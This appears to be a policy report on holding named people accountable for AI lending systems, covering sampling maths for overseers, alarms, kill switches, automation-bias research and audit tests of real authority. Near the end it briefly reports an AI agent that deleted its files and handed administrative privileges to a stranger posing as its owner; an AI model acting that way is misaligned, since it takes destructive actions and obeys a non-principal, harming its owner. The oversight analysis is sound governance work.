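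These findings are informed opinion, because no published case has yet tested the regime on AI. Most firms also prefer guidance to new duties. The boundary between consultant and approver may be less sharp than it appears in the table. An underwriter who accepts every recommendation is formally a consultant, even though the AI is making the decisions.

Firms have also been observers for longer than the spectrum suggests. Lenders have long used automatic scoring to decide on loans, with senior managers accountable for results they did not read. Mills recognised this and noted that adding AI to an already automated process hardly changes the human role. But the older models mostly did one narrow task and behaved predictably once in use. A general-purpose model can give different answers to similar questions, and an agent can choose its own steps.

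The FCA's November 2026 statement on AI agents confirmed that a manager who acts as an observer can still be accountable. It left open how much observing would be enough, a question respondents had put to Mills.

Few firms need the answer urgently. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, 80% of the firms in the 2026 survey had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the survey, so 2% is roughly two firms. The firms also described themselves, and may have called an agent supervised just because somebody glances at its work.

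### One overseer and 20,000 decisions

Suppose the online lender's software decides 20,000 applications a day and one overseer checks some of them. At three minutes each, the overseer can read 140 in seven hours, or 0.7% of the total. If 0.5% of the decisions are wrong, the software makes 100 mistakes a day. The chance that a random sample of 140 contains none of them is 0.995^140, or about 0.50, so an overseer who does the job properly will still find nothing wrong on about half of all days.

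The lender would need 143 overseers to read every decision, but far fewer to find out that the software makes mistakes. A random sample of 598 decisions has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake, and five overseers could read that many in a day. A single overseer has a 97% chance of finding a mistake within five working days, but the software will have made about 500 mistakes by then.

But the overseer can learn very little from one mistake, because a few are normal. The lender needs to know whether the error rate has risen. In a five-day week the overseer reads 700 decisions and should expect to find three or four mistakes, or seven if the rate doubles. An overseer who raises the alarm at seven mistakes will miss the doubling in about 45% of weeks and raise a false alarm in about one in 15 weeks when the rate is normal.

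The lender can do better by choosing which decisions to check. Suppose it can pick out 2,000 applications a day that contain 80 of the 100 mistakes, perhaps those from people with irregular incomes. The error rate in that group is 4%, so the chance that 140 checks find nothing falls to about 0.3%. This assumes that somebody already knows where the software goes wrong. If the supplier's next update creates a fault among applicants with steady salaries, an overseer who checks only the group with irregular incomes will miss it.

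Some random checks are therefore worth keeping. If the overseer uses 40 of the 140 daily checks on a random sample of the other 18,000 decisions, and a new fault affects 1% of those decisions, the overseer has a 33% chance of catching it on the first day and an 87% chance within five days.

Alarms cover every decision, since a computer can count refusals even if nobody reads them. If the lender normally refuses 4,000 applications a day, chance alone will rarely push the number above 4,170. An alarm set at that level has about a 99% chance of going off on a day when a fault adds 300 refusals. The usual 100 mistakes will never set it off, because the normal figure already includes them. It also won't catch a fault that refuses 300 good applicants and accepts 300 bad ones, which leaves the total unchanged. The calculation assumes that one day's applicants are much like another's, so a busy shopping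 weekend could easily cause a false alarm.

Limits on what the software can do reduce the harm from its mistakes, even if nobody finds them. The lender could require a person to approve every loan above €500, or let a new version handle only 2,000 applications a day for its first week. At the same error rate, the new version would make ten mistakes a day instead of 100, so fewer people would suffer before the overseer found a mistake. The overseer's chance of finding one in a random sample of 140 decisions would hardly change, because it depends on how many decisions the overseer reads and hardly at all on how many the software makes.

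A €500 limit has to apply to the total lent to each person, because a limit on each loan does little if the software can grant the same person four loans of €500. Approvals also take time from the same seven hours as sampling, so an overseer with 140 large loans to approve has no time left to sample.

All these figures assume that the overseer recognises every mistake. If the overseer recognises only 60% of them, the chance that a day of random checks reveals no mistakes rises from about 50% to 66%.

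### Answering for the limits

If nobody can read every decision, the named person could answer for the limits on the system, the monitoring and the power to shut it down. Mills describes the human role as "setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes". This approach also suits the British test of reasonable steps, which concerns how a manager ran the business, not whether every loan was right. The head of lending can decide on the €500 limit, explain the alarm settings and prove that somebody tested the off switch in March.

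This answer works well when the supplier makes a mistake. Suppose an update makes the software refuse more self-employed people. They make up 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants, and refusals among them rise from 200 a day to 350. Total refusals rise only to about 4,150, so the general alarm probably won't go off on the first day. An alarm for self-employed applicants alone almost certainly would. The head of lending could not have predicted the update but could have asked for that second alarm, and a regulator can fairly ask why there wasn't one.

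Giving a named person authority over an AI system works less well for shutdown, because the organisation may have no other way to do the work. The head of lending may be allowed to switch the software off, but 20,000 people will apply the next day and the lender has staff to assess only a few hundred. An online lender can close for a day and lose some money, but a bank that uses AI to check payments for fraud cannot stop checking them, and may not be able to stop making payments either. The power to shut down depends on having an older version, another supplier or a manual process ready, and the named person should also be accountable for making sure one is.

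A head of lending could set generous limits, stay within them and claim to have done everything required. Under this approach, the named person should decide in writing whether 100 mistakes a day are tolerable, with reasons that a regulator can question. If nobody decides, the software's existing error rate becomes the standard by default.

Some decisions should also stay outside the arrangement. Repossessing someone's home, for example, does more harm than wrongly refusing a €200 loan and is harder to reverse. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks and keep stronger controls over those with serious effects on customers. A person who must approve each serious decision can reasonably answer for it, as long as the lender allows enough time to read it.

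### The applicant who got the wrong answer

Suppose the head of lending set sensible limits, chose good alarms and kept a fallback ready, but the software still makes 100 mistakes a day, perhaps 50 of them wrong refusals. Those 50 people have no loan, even though no named person has done anything wrong. Punishing the head of lending would not help them anyway, because a senior manager answers to the regulator and a fine does not go to the customer.

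They need the lender itself to answer for each decision, whether or not any individual was at fault. They also need someone who can review their case and change the result. The lender can afford this, because if one in ten of the 50 complains and each complaint takes half an hour, one employee can handle them all in two and a half hours a day. That employee needs the authority to overturn the software's decisions and a record of the reasons for each one.

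The other 45 are harder to help, because most of them will never know the refusal was a mistake. Mills warned that when AI acts continuously, customers may suffer harm before they know it. In a survey of 5,026 consumers for the review, 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong.

People who follow bad financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot can have even less protection, because there may be no regulated firm involved and so no senior manager to hold accountable. Mills found that many consumers did not realise they might have little or no formal right to redress in such cases, and recommended that the FCA review these tools within three to six months. Nobody can sue the chatbot itself, because AI systems have no legal personality.

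Giving the named person one more duty could close part of the gap for customers of regulated firms. When the overseer finds a fault, the head of lending would have to ensure that the lender searches its past decisions for everyone the fault affected and corrects their cases. This would be possible only if the lender had recorded which version of the model made each decision, and the lender may not know the version unless its contract requires the supplier to disclose it.

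## Evidence on whether naming people changes conduct and catches errors

A person who must answer for an AI system can prevent harm only if the prospect of being questioned changes what they do and they can recognise a wrong output. Suppose an overseer at a bank closely checks half of the lending software's wrong refusals and recognises one in five of those as wrong. The overseer catches 10% of the mistakes. If the threat of a penalty makes the overseer closely check 90% of the wrong refusals, they catch only 18%, because they still take four in five of those they check for good decisions.

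Very little research covers both conduct and error detection. Most of the evidence on conduct comes from banks, where regulators were naming people as accountable well before the current wave of AI. Studies of error detection are mostly experiments in which participants were not accountable to anyone.

### What bankers say about being accountable

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on regulatory data, interviews with practitioners, responses from the PRA's own supervisors, and a voluntary survey of 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. At each firm, the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime answered one part of the survey, and the unit that implemented it answered the other.

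| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in the industry has changed for the better | 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms |
| Working practices have improved for the respondent and immediate colleagues | 83% of senior managers |
| Handovers between managers have improved | 94% of firms |
| The regime has made it easier, at least occasionally, to hold individuals to account | 94% of firms |
| The industry has become more averse to risk | Half of firms |
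| The regime has not made any senior post hard to fill | 83% of firms |

The result on handovers matters for AI, because a new manager may inherit dozens of models that somebody else approved.

These figures are impressive, but they came from people who ran the regime inside their firms and were answering their regulator. The PRA advised some caution for this reason. Senior managers also saw more improvement in the industry as a whole than in their own part of it. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. A balanced sample of 120 can describe 1,500 firms fairly well, so the sample size matters less than the respondents' reasons to sound positive, which would have remained even if all 1,500 had been surveyed.

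Less senior employees are a better check because they have less reason to overstate the regime's benefits. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked staff at its member firms whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The PRA reports that 58% agreed in 2016 and 66% in 2019, though a third still did not agree. The mix of employees surveyed was also changing, which may account for some of the rise.

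The disciplinary records are harder to reconcile with the survey. Firms must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts between them. Senior managers may have behaved very well, or firms may still find it difficult to discipline them, despite what firms told the PRA about holding individuals to account.

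Academic research has also produced mixed findings. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concluded that the SM&CR was fit for purpose in principle but was falling short in practice. Hickman and Alan Brener then interviewed practitioners, several of whom said that the regime had made decision-making more conscientious, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2024). Kokkinis and Keller (2026), in *Organisational culture in UK finance at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 senior managers and regulatory staff in 2022 and 2023. They found that an old and much-criticised culture "still holds sway", although firms are moving away from it. They attribute the change to public opinion, competition and staff attitudes as well as to regulation.

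Australia's evidence is slightly more encouraging. Its Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which preceded the current scheme, began in July 2018. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations, including both accountable executives and people who reported to them. They concluded that the regime made executives feel more accountable and take more care. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, an account of the same research, adds that committees became less prone to groupthink once members realised that individuals would have to answer for decisions. This matters for AI because a committee often approves a new model, and each member may assume that another has read the test results. The Australian regulator, APRA, also found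 clearer individual accountability, but it was reviewing its own regime.

### Why there are no good figures on risk

Researchers could go beyond self-reports by comparing banks under such a regime with similar banks outside it. No published econometric study appears to have isolated the effect of the SM&CR or the Australian regime on risk-taking, pay or turnover, so there is no reliable estimate of the size of either regime's effect.

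The timing of accountability regimes makes it difficult to study whether naming people changes conduct. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reached every British bank on the same day in March 2016, three months before the vote to leave the European Union, so a researcher would struggle to separate the effects of the two. Insurers joined in December 2018, but they are a flawed comparison group because their senior staff were already under a similar interim regime. In Australia, large banks came under the country's regime a year before the others, but in 2018 a Royal Commission was also questioning executives about misconduct in televised hearings, which may have made them more careful.

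Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the SM&CR had made these cuts larger or more frequent. Researchers have detailed pay data covering the start of the regime. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* uses regulatory records on staff at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019, but it studies the limit on bonuses and the rules that delay their payment.

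Other research shows that personal incentives can affect a bank's risk. Yerramilli (2025) compared British and EU banks before and after Britain removed the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses. British banks' leverage and systematic risk (how strongly their shares move with the market) both rose significantly. Their credit risk and their risk of extreme losses did not, possibly because other post-crisis rules limited them. But people may respond quite differently to named responsibility, since it adds to what a banker can lose rather than limiting what a banker can gain, as a bonus cap does.

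In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s, when new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. They compared bankers who married after the laws took effect, and so had more protection, with bankers who had married earlier. Banks run by the better-protected bankers took on more debt and lost more in the depression that followed. This is decent evidence that personal financial risk makes bankers careful. But these bankers stood to lose their family's money if the bank failed, whereas a British senior manager faces a fine that regulators have seldom imposed.

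Fines are rare, but that may not matter much. Hickman and Brener's academic article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), reports that a lack of enforcement appeared to matter little except for the signal it sends.

### Defensive records, unwanted posts and slower adoption

Half of the firms in the PRA's survey said that the industry had become more risk-averse, and some blamed uncertainty about what they had to document. UK Finance's *SMCR*, a trade body's summary of its own survey, reports complaints that the regime made people focus on recording decisions rather than the wider culture. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers who felt compelled to "lawyer up". *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that firms may come to equate a sound culture with compliance and rely on tick-box measures.

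For AI, this could mean that every model has a thick file but nobody has time to examine the model itself. Some of the paperwork is still valuable, because writing a record before the decision can make the author notice a missing test. This is much less likely when the record is written afterwards to protect the author.

The effect may also be limited to senior managers, and most of the people who adjust and monitor models are below that level. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banking institutions and found more caution among them, but less evidence of change among other staff.

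Early reports suggested that bankers would avoid the named posts. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* described some who played down their importance, and Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported less interest in senior roles. By 2020 most of this fear had passed. A few firms still had trouble filling the posts of chief operations officer and chief risk officer because the responsibilities were so broad. Both posts often carry some responsibility for AI. Some firms also found it hard to recruit from technology companies, though the PRA attributed this partly to demand for those skills.

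Nobody has measured how much personal accountability slows AI adoption. The Treasury Committee heard that it slows adoption in some areas, but most firms in the regulators' 2026 survey had already deployed AI agents, so it has evidently not stopped them from adopting AI. It could still delay particular uses, but a firm that never bought a tool has no results from which to judge whether its caution did any harm.

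### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists have studied accountability under more controlled conditions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to somebody. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they knew, before they formed an opinion, that they would answer to an audience:

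- whose views they did not know;
- that cared about accuracy;
- that cared about how they reached the decision more than how it turned out;
- that was reasonably well informed; and
- that had a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it without much thought. If they learn only after making a decision that they must defend it, they look for arguments in its favour. People who must answer for outcomes may also persist with a failing project, because stopping would mean admitting failure. Accountability can even make judgement worse when a case file contains irrelevant details, since a person trying hard to be thorough may give them weight. It also cannot give people knowledge they lack.

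The British "reasonable steps" standard fits this list fairly well. It concerns the process more than the result, the regulator has a legitimate reason to ask, and senior managers know about the duty before they approve anything. The vagueness that firms complain about may help, because a manager who cannot guess the FCA's preferred answer has to work one out. Very detailed guidance would be fairer to managers but might encourage them to copy it. Lerner and Tetlock do not say how much fairness is worth giving up for better thinking, and participants in the experiments risked embarrassment rather than their careers.

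An American Chief AI Officer is in a worse position, because the White House clearly wants agencies to use more AI. An overseer whose team leader counts completed cases has the same problem. Both know what their superiors want, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to let the system run.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability changes how people use automated aids. Participants did simulated flight tasks with an aid that was usually right but sometimes missed a problem or recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. The researchers made some participants accountable and varied what they were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions relied less blindly on the aid. Those accountable for something else, such as speed, did not improve in the same way.

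This is the most direct support for the idea that naming someone can reduce over-reliance on a machine. But the effect may depend on what that person is held accountable for. A bank that judges its overseers on the number of cases they clear as well as on accuracy may lose the benefit.

The result may not carry over to experienced professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. If a good loan officer already feels responsible for borrowers, naming that officer in a register may add very little.

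Participants in the flight tasks could find the right answer by checking another instrument, but a loan officer has no way to check whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### The Commission's experiment on hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender.

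The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. 460 worked alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Those with AI could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

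The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and overseers sometimes overrode the fair AI to follow their own prejudices.

The Commission has summarised the result in two different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both can be true, because people can give good and bad advice the same small weight. Both findings are a concern for a law that relies on overseers to tell good advice from bad.

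The researchers told the overseers that the generic AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The overseers were free to override it, yet the discrimination continued, so a failure to detect bias cannot fully explain the result. Money may be one reason. The generic lending model was about 92% accurate and the fair one about 85%, although the researchers did not test either on a separate set of data. An overseer who wanted to pick the best performer therefore had some reason to prefer the generic model. In follow-up sessions with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override.

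These professionals did not have to explain their decisions to a regulator or a rejected applicant. A real bank can face a discrimination claim, and its overseers know that. The experiment therefore tests what people do when they can override but have little reason to. Many workplaces may be like that, but one where accountability is working would not be.

### Newer experiments on people who review AI

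Experiments have found that overseers have trouble correcting biased AI even when the task resembles their ordinary work. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people to screen CVs with the help of simulated AI. Participants who worked alone or with neutral AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant.

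*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half of them received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% on average for their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the doctors who received advice without those errors. The trial was small, but the participants had professional knowledge and specific training, two of the things the EU's AI Act requires of an overseer.

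The effort needed to disagree also affects whether people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably. If a bank lets a loan officer approve the software's refusal with one click but requires a written justification that takes ten minutes to overrule it, the bank is probably discouraging the officer from correcting the software's mistakes, even though it hired the officer to do so and allows overrides.

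Practice does not necessarily teach people to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to do this even after working with a poor algorithm over several rounds and receiving an explanation of how it worked.

None of these experiments compared people who would have to answer personally for a missed error with people who would not.

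### Green's case against required oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. It argues that these policies can be worse than having none.

The second part of the argument is that requiring a person to check a tool's output makes the tool easier to adopt and the agency and supplier behind it harder to hold responsible. The promise of a check reassures the public, and it makes officials who doubt a faulty or controversial tool feel safer adopting it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who should have caught the mistake.

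Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

The first part of Green's argument has held up well in newer experiments. The second part is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can show what they require but not what officials would have done without them. Green is right about cases where having an overseer persuaded a hesitant minister to approve a tool. But the overseer legitimised nothing, and may do a little good, if the agency would have bought the tool anyway. Probably both happen, and nobody knows in what proportion.

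The argument also applies more strongly to some named people than to others. A caseworker who inherits a bad system can only try to catch its errors one by one. A British senior manager or a Canadian deputy head can decline to use the system, and can notice that a test report is missing without having to spot individual errors. American and European rules also require more than a human check. American agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, and the EU will require suppliers to meet design standards. These rules address part of Green's objection, as long as officials do not use the overseer as an excuse for weak tests.

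### Cases where people caught the errors

Overseers sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used an algorithm's risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the software to display the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

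This evidence is valuable because it comes from actual work with families. The staff had other information about the case, including what the caller had told them, and they had made such decisions before the algorithm was introduced. An overseer who sees only a score and a summary has neither advantage. A bank that replaced its experienced loan officers with people hired to monitor the software would lose much of what made oversight work in Pennsylvania.

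Screen design can also reduce over-reliance on AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people think before they accepted advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an employer who chooses software by staff preference may choose the wrong version. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that more time helped people move away from a wrong recommendation.

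In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let people experience a decision aid's failures during training. Those people then checked the aid more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. This may explain why ordinary courses on AI disappoint, since telling a loan officer that the software makes mistakes is different from letting the officer approve a mistake in practice and then revealing it.

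An overseer who catches errors can still make the results worse by overruling good decisions. Suppose software makes 1,000 lending decisions, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer who overrules 60% of the wrong ones corrects 30. If the same overseer also overrules 10% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 95 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 115. The overseer reduces the total only by overruling fewer than 30 of the correct decisions, or about 3%.

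Personal accountability could give an overseer a reason to overrule the AI too often, if they will be questioned only about the errors they missed, or too seldom, if they must justify every override. Holding the overseer accountable for overall accuracy, as in the more successful conditions of the flight experiment, avoids both problems, but the bank then has to find out which decisions were right.

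### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured whether any scheme that makes named people accountable for AI reduces harm to the people organisations use it on. British regulators have counted the firms that name an accountable person, and American agencies have reported which safeguards they completed, but these data do not show whether fewer people lost a loan or a benefit by mistake.

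Some of the rules will create useful comparisons. When the EU's duties start in December 2027, older lending software will be exempt unless its design changes significantly. Researchers could compare wrongful refusals at banks that use exempt software with those at banks that must assign overseers, though the newer software may also be better. Canada offers a cleaner comparison in principle, because a system that scores just over 50% for risk needs a more senior approver than one that scores just under. But there may be too few systems near the threshold, and staff who want to avoid needing the deputy head's approval can adjust their answers to stay below 50%.

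An experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could repeat the Joint Research Centre's design with two groups of professionals, one expecting to explain their choices to an equality regulator and the other expecting no questions. Within each group, some could stop the model while others could only record an objection. If accountability reduced discrimination only among those who could stop the model, lawmakers would have a strong reason to require that the named person have that power.

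## Testing whether the named person has real authority

An auditor can find out within a few weeks whether the named person could have stopped a particular system. Suppose a supplier sells the same loan-scoring software to a British bank, an EU bank subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, and a US federal loan programme. In March the supplier releases an update that treats months of parental leave as unemployment. Each lender receives 10,000 applications a month, including 400 from people who have recently returned from leave. Monthly refusals in this group rise from 100 to 220, so each lender wrongly refuses about 120 people a month. Total refusals rise only from 2,000 to 2,120, which could easily pass for normal variation.

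All three lenders have a named person and documents to prove it. The auditor has to establish whether that person could have found out about the 120 people and helped them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if they have:

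- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- access to knowledge, so that they know enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that they can choose an action and carry it out, which is hard for someone exhausted or numbed by hours of dull monitoring; and
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

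Causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an intervention that the workplace routinely ignores. In their account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacked one of them could not have prevented the harm and does not deserve blame, so applying the test can clear a named person as well as expose an arrangement that exists only on paper.

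Intentions are the hardest of the four to audit because an auditor can't observe them directly. But an auditor can check a manager's incentives by reading their bonus plan. For example, a head of lending who earns more when the software processes more loans has a reason to leave it running.

Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions from philosophy, law and psychology, and did not test them on overseers at work. They also left open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. This is reasonable in a definition, but it makes it hard for an auditor to show that a bank falls short. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), two of whom worked on the earlier paper, warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count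 as compliant.

Later work makes the conditions easier to apply. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate oversight of single outputs from oversight of the system's performance over time and its compliance with rules and contracts. A loan officer may meet all four conditions for overseeing single outputs but none for overseeing the system. When Gaube and colleagues tested their method on a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. They also ask whether an intervention is feasible, since a person may have permission to stop a system that the organisation cannot do without. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, similarly notes that a formal right to override cannot guarantee that the institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override.

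In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that research on oversight concentrates on the supervisor and neglects the stop itself, including who may order one, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI failures. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but never came, the technical means was mostly what was missing for vehicles and robots, while for harms such as biased risk scoring, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. The 80% is not a rate for AI systems in general, because a fault that someone stops early may never reach such a database. But the finding on risk scoring is directly relevant to the three lenders, and suggests that an auditor should check whether anyone has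 the authority to stop the system before checking whether they have the technical means.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) expect the person in charge of an AI agent to set its limits in advance, as Mills does. They add that if something goes wrong, this person must give reasons for those limits, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. They think an organisation that cannot oversee an agent this way should postpone using it. An auditor could ask to see the limits, with dates, and the reasons for the latest change.

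### The same fault at three lenders

| | UK bank | EU bank | US federal loan programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did the lender name? | The head of retail banking, and probably the chief operations and chief risk officers for their own areas | The loan officers it assigned as overseers | The CAIO, and the official who signed the impact assessment, probably the head of loans |
| Who approved the system? | Whoever the bank's own rules empower, perhaps a committee | Whoever the bank's management chose | The head of loans, who accepted the risk after an independent review |
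| Who could stop it? | The head of retail banking, if IT staff carry out the order | Loan officers can reverse single refusals, but the bank may reserve the full stop for a manager | The head of loans, or the agency if a safeguard is missing, which the CAIO can insist on |
| Who would learn of the error? | Staff who monitor the model, then the head of retail banking if they pass it on | A loan officer who reads the files, then the supplier and regulator if the bank reports it | Programme staff who monitor the software, then the CAIO if they pass it on |
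| What standard applies? | Reasonable steps | Necessary competence, training, authority and support, which the bank must ensure | OMB's safeguards, which the agency must apply |
| Who judges? | The FCA and the PRA | The national regulator judges the bank, and the bank judges its loan officers | The agency head and OMB, while auditors and Congress can ask questions |
| What does the person face? | A fine or a ban | Possible discipline at work, but no fine under the AI Act | Possible discipline or removal from the post, but no special penalty |

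At the British bank, the head of retail banking has the power to stop the software and a strong personal reason to do so, but may not know about the fault. The bank may not record who has been on parental leave. If it doesn't, no monthly report could reveal the pattern, and the head of retail banking would have to learn of it from a complaint or an alert employee. An auditor should therefore spend most of the time checking what information the head of retail banking receives.

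The EU bank has the opposite problem. A loan officer who finds three recent payslips in the file of a woman refused for being unemployed can see at once that something is wrong. The officer can approve her loan, but the software will go on refusing other parents unless the bank has given the officer the power to stop it, or a quick way to reach someone who can.

In the American programme, the head of loans approved the software, can stop using it and should receive the monitoring results, so one person has both the power and the information to act. But the head of loans may not want to stop using the software, because they also want the programme to process applications quickly and face no special penalty for the 120 refusals. The CAIO can intervene if a safeguard has lapsed. If nobody noticed the effect of the March update, the CAIO could argue that the monitoring was inadequate and that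 the agency must repair it or stop using the software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the title term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

The loan officers at the EU bank are the most exposed to this risk because their initials are on the refusals. Blaming them might not make their successors more careful. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash, than people who had a choice. If loan officers react the same way, those who cannot change the result will feel less responsible for it and may stop looking for errors.

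### What an auditor can measure

A record that somebody approved each decision is very weak evidence of real authority. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and what happens afterwards. Each measure can mislead an auditor who uses it alone.

| Indicator | Encouraging result | How it can mislead | What to check as well |
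|---|---|---|---|
| Stop orders issued and obeyed | The named person ordered a stop and the software stopped | No orders may mean no serious faults, and the one order on record may concern a system nobody wanted | A rehearsed stop |
| Time from alarm to halt | A few hours | The alarm may have come months late | Time since the first wrong decision |
| Refused approvals or waivers | The person turned down a project that senior colleagues wanted | Staff may not submit weak projects to a strict official, who then has nothing to refuse | Withdrawn projects, and conditions attached to approvals |
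| Override rate | Close to the software's known error rate | The overseer may be overturning the wrong decisions | Planted errors |
| Control of budget and staff | The person can pay for a test without the system owner's consent | A large budget may already be committed to promoting AI | A test that the person actually commissioned |
| Date of naming | Before the failure | The organisation may have chosen a convenient scapegoat in advance | Whom staff would call to stop the system |

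The auditor can check the last row in an afternoon by asking ten employees whom they would call, before showing them the official document. If eight name the head of IT and the document names the head of retail banking, the bank has probably named the wrong person. An investigation after the failure might reach the same answer by tracing who finally stopped the software, but by then the 120 people a month will already have been refused.

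Stop orders are the most direct evidence of authority, but a well-run system may go years without one, so the auditor can arrange a rehearsal. The named person orders a stop at a quiet hour, and the auditor checks whether the software stops scoring applications everywhere, including those that arrive through brokers or the mobile app. The auditor should also have someone without authority give the order, because a stop that anyone can order is no evidence of the named person's authority. Perez recounts a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

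Measures of response time should also include the delay before the alarm. Suppose the British bank halts the software two hours after an alarm, but the alarm came three months after the update. By then the bank had already wrongly refused about 360 people, and the head of retail banking's quick reaction helped none of them.

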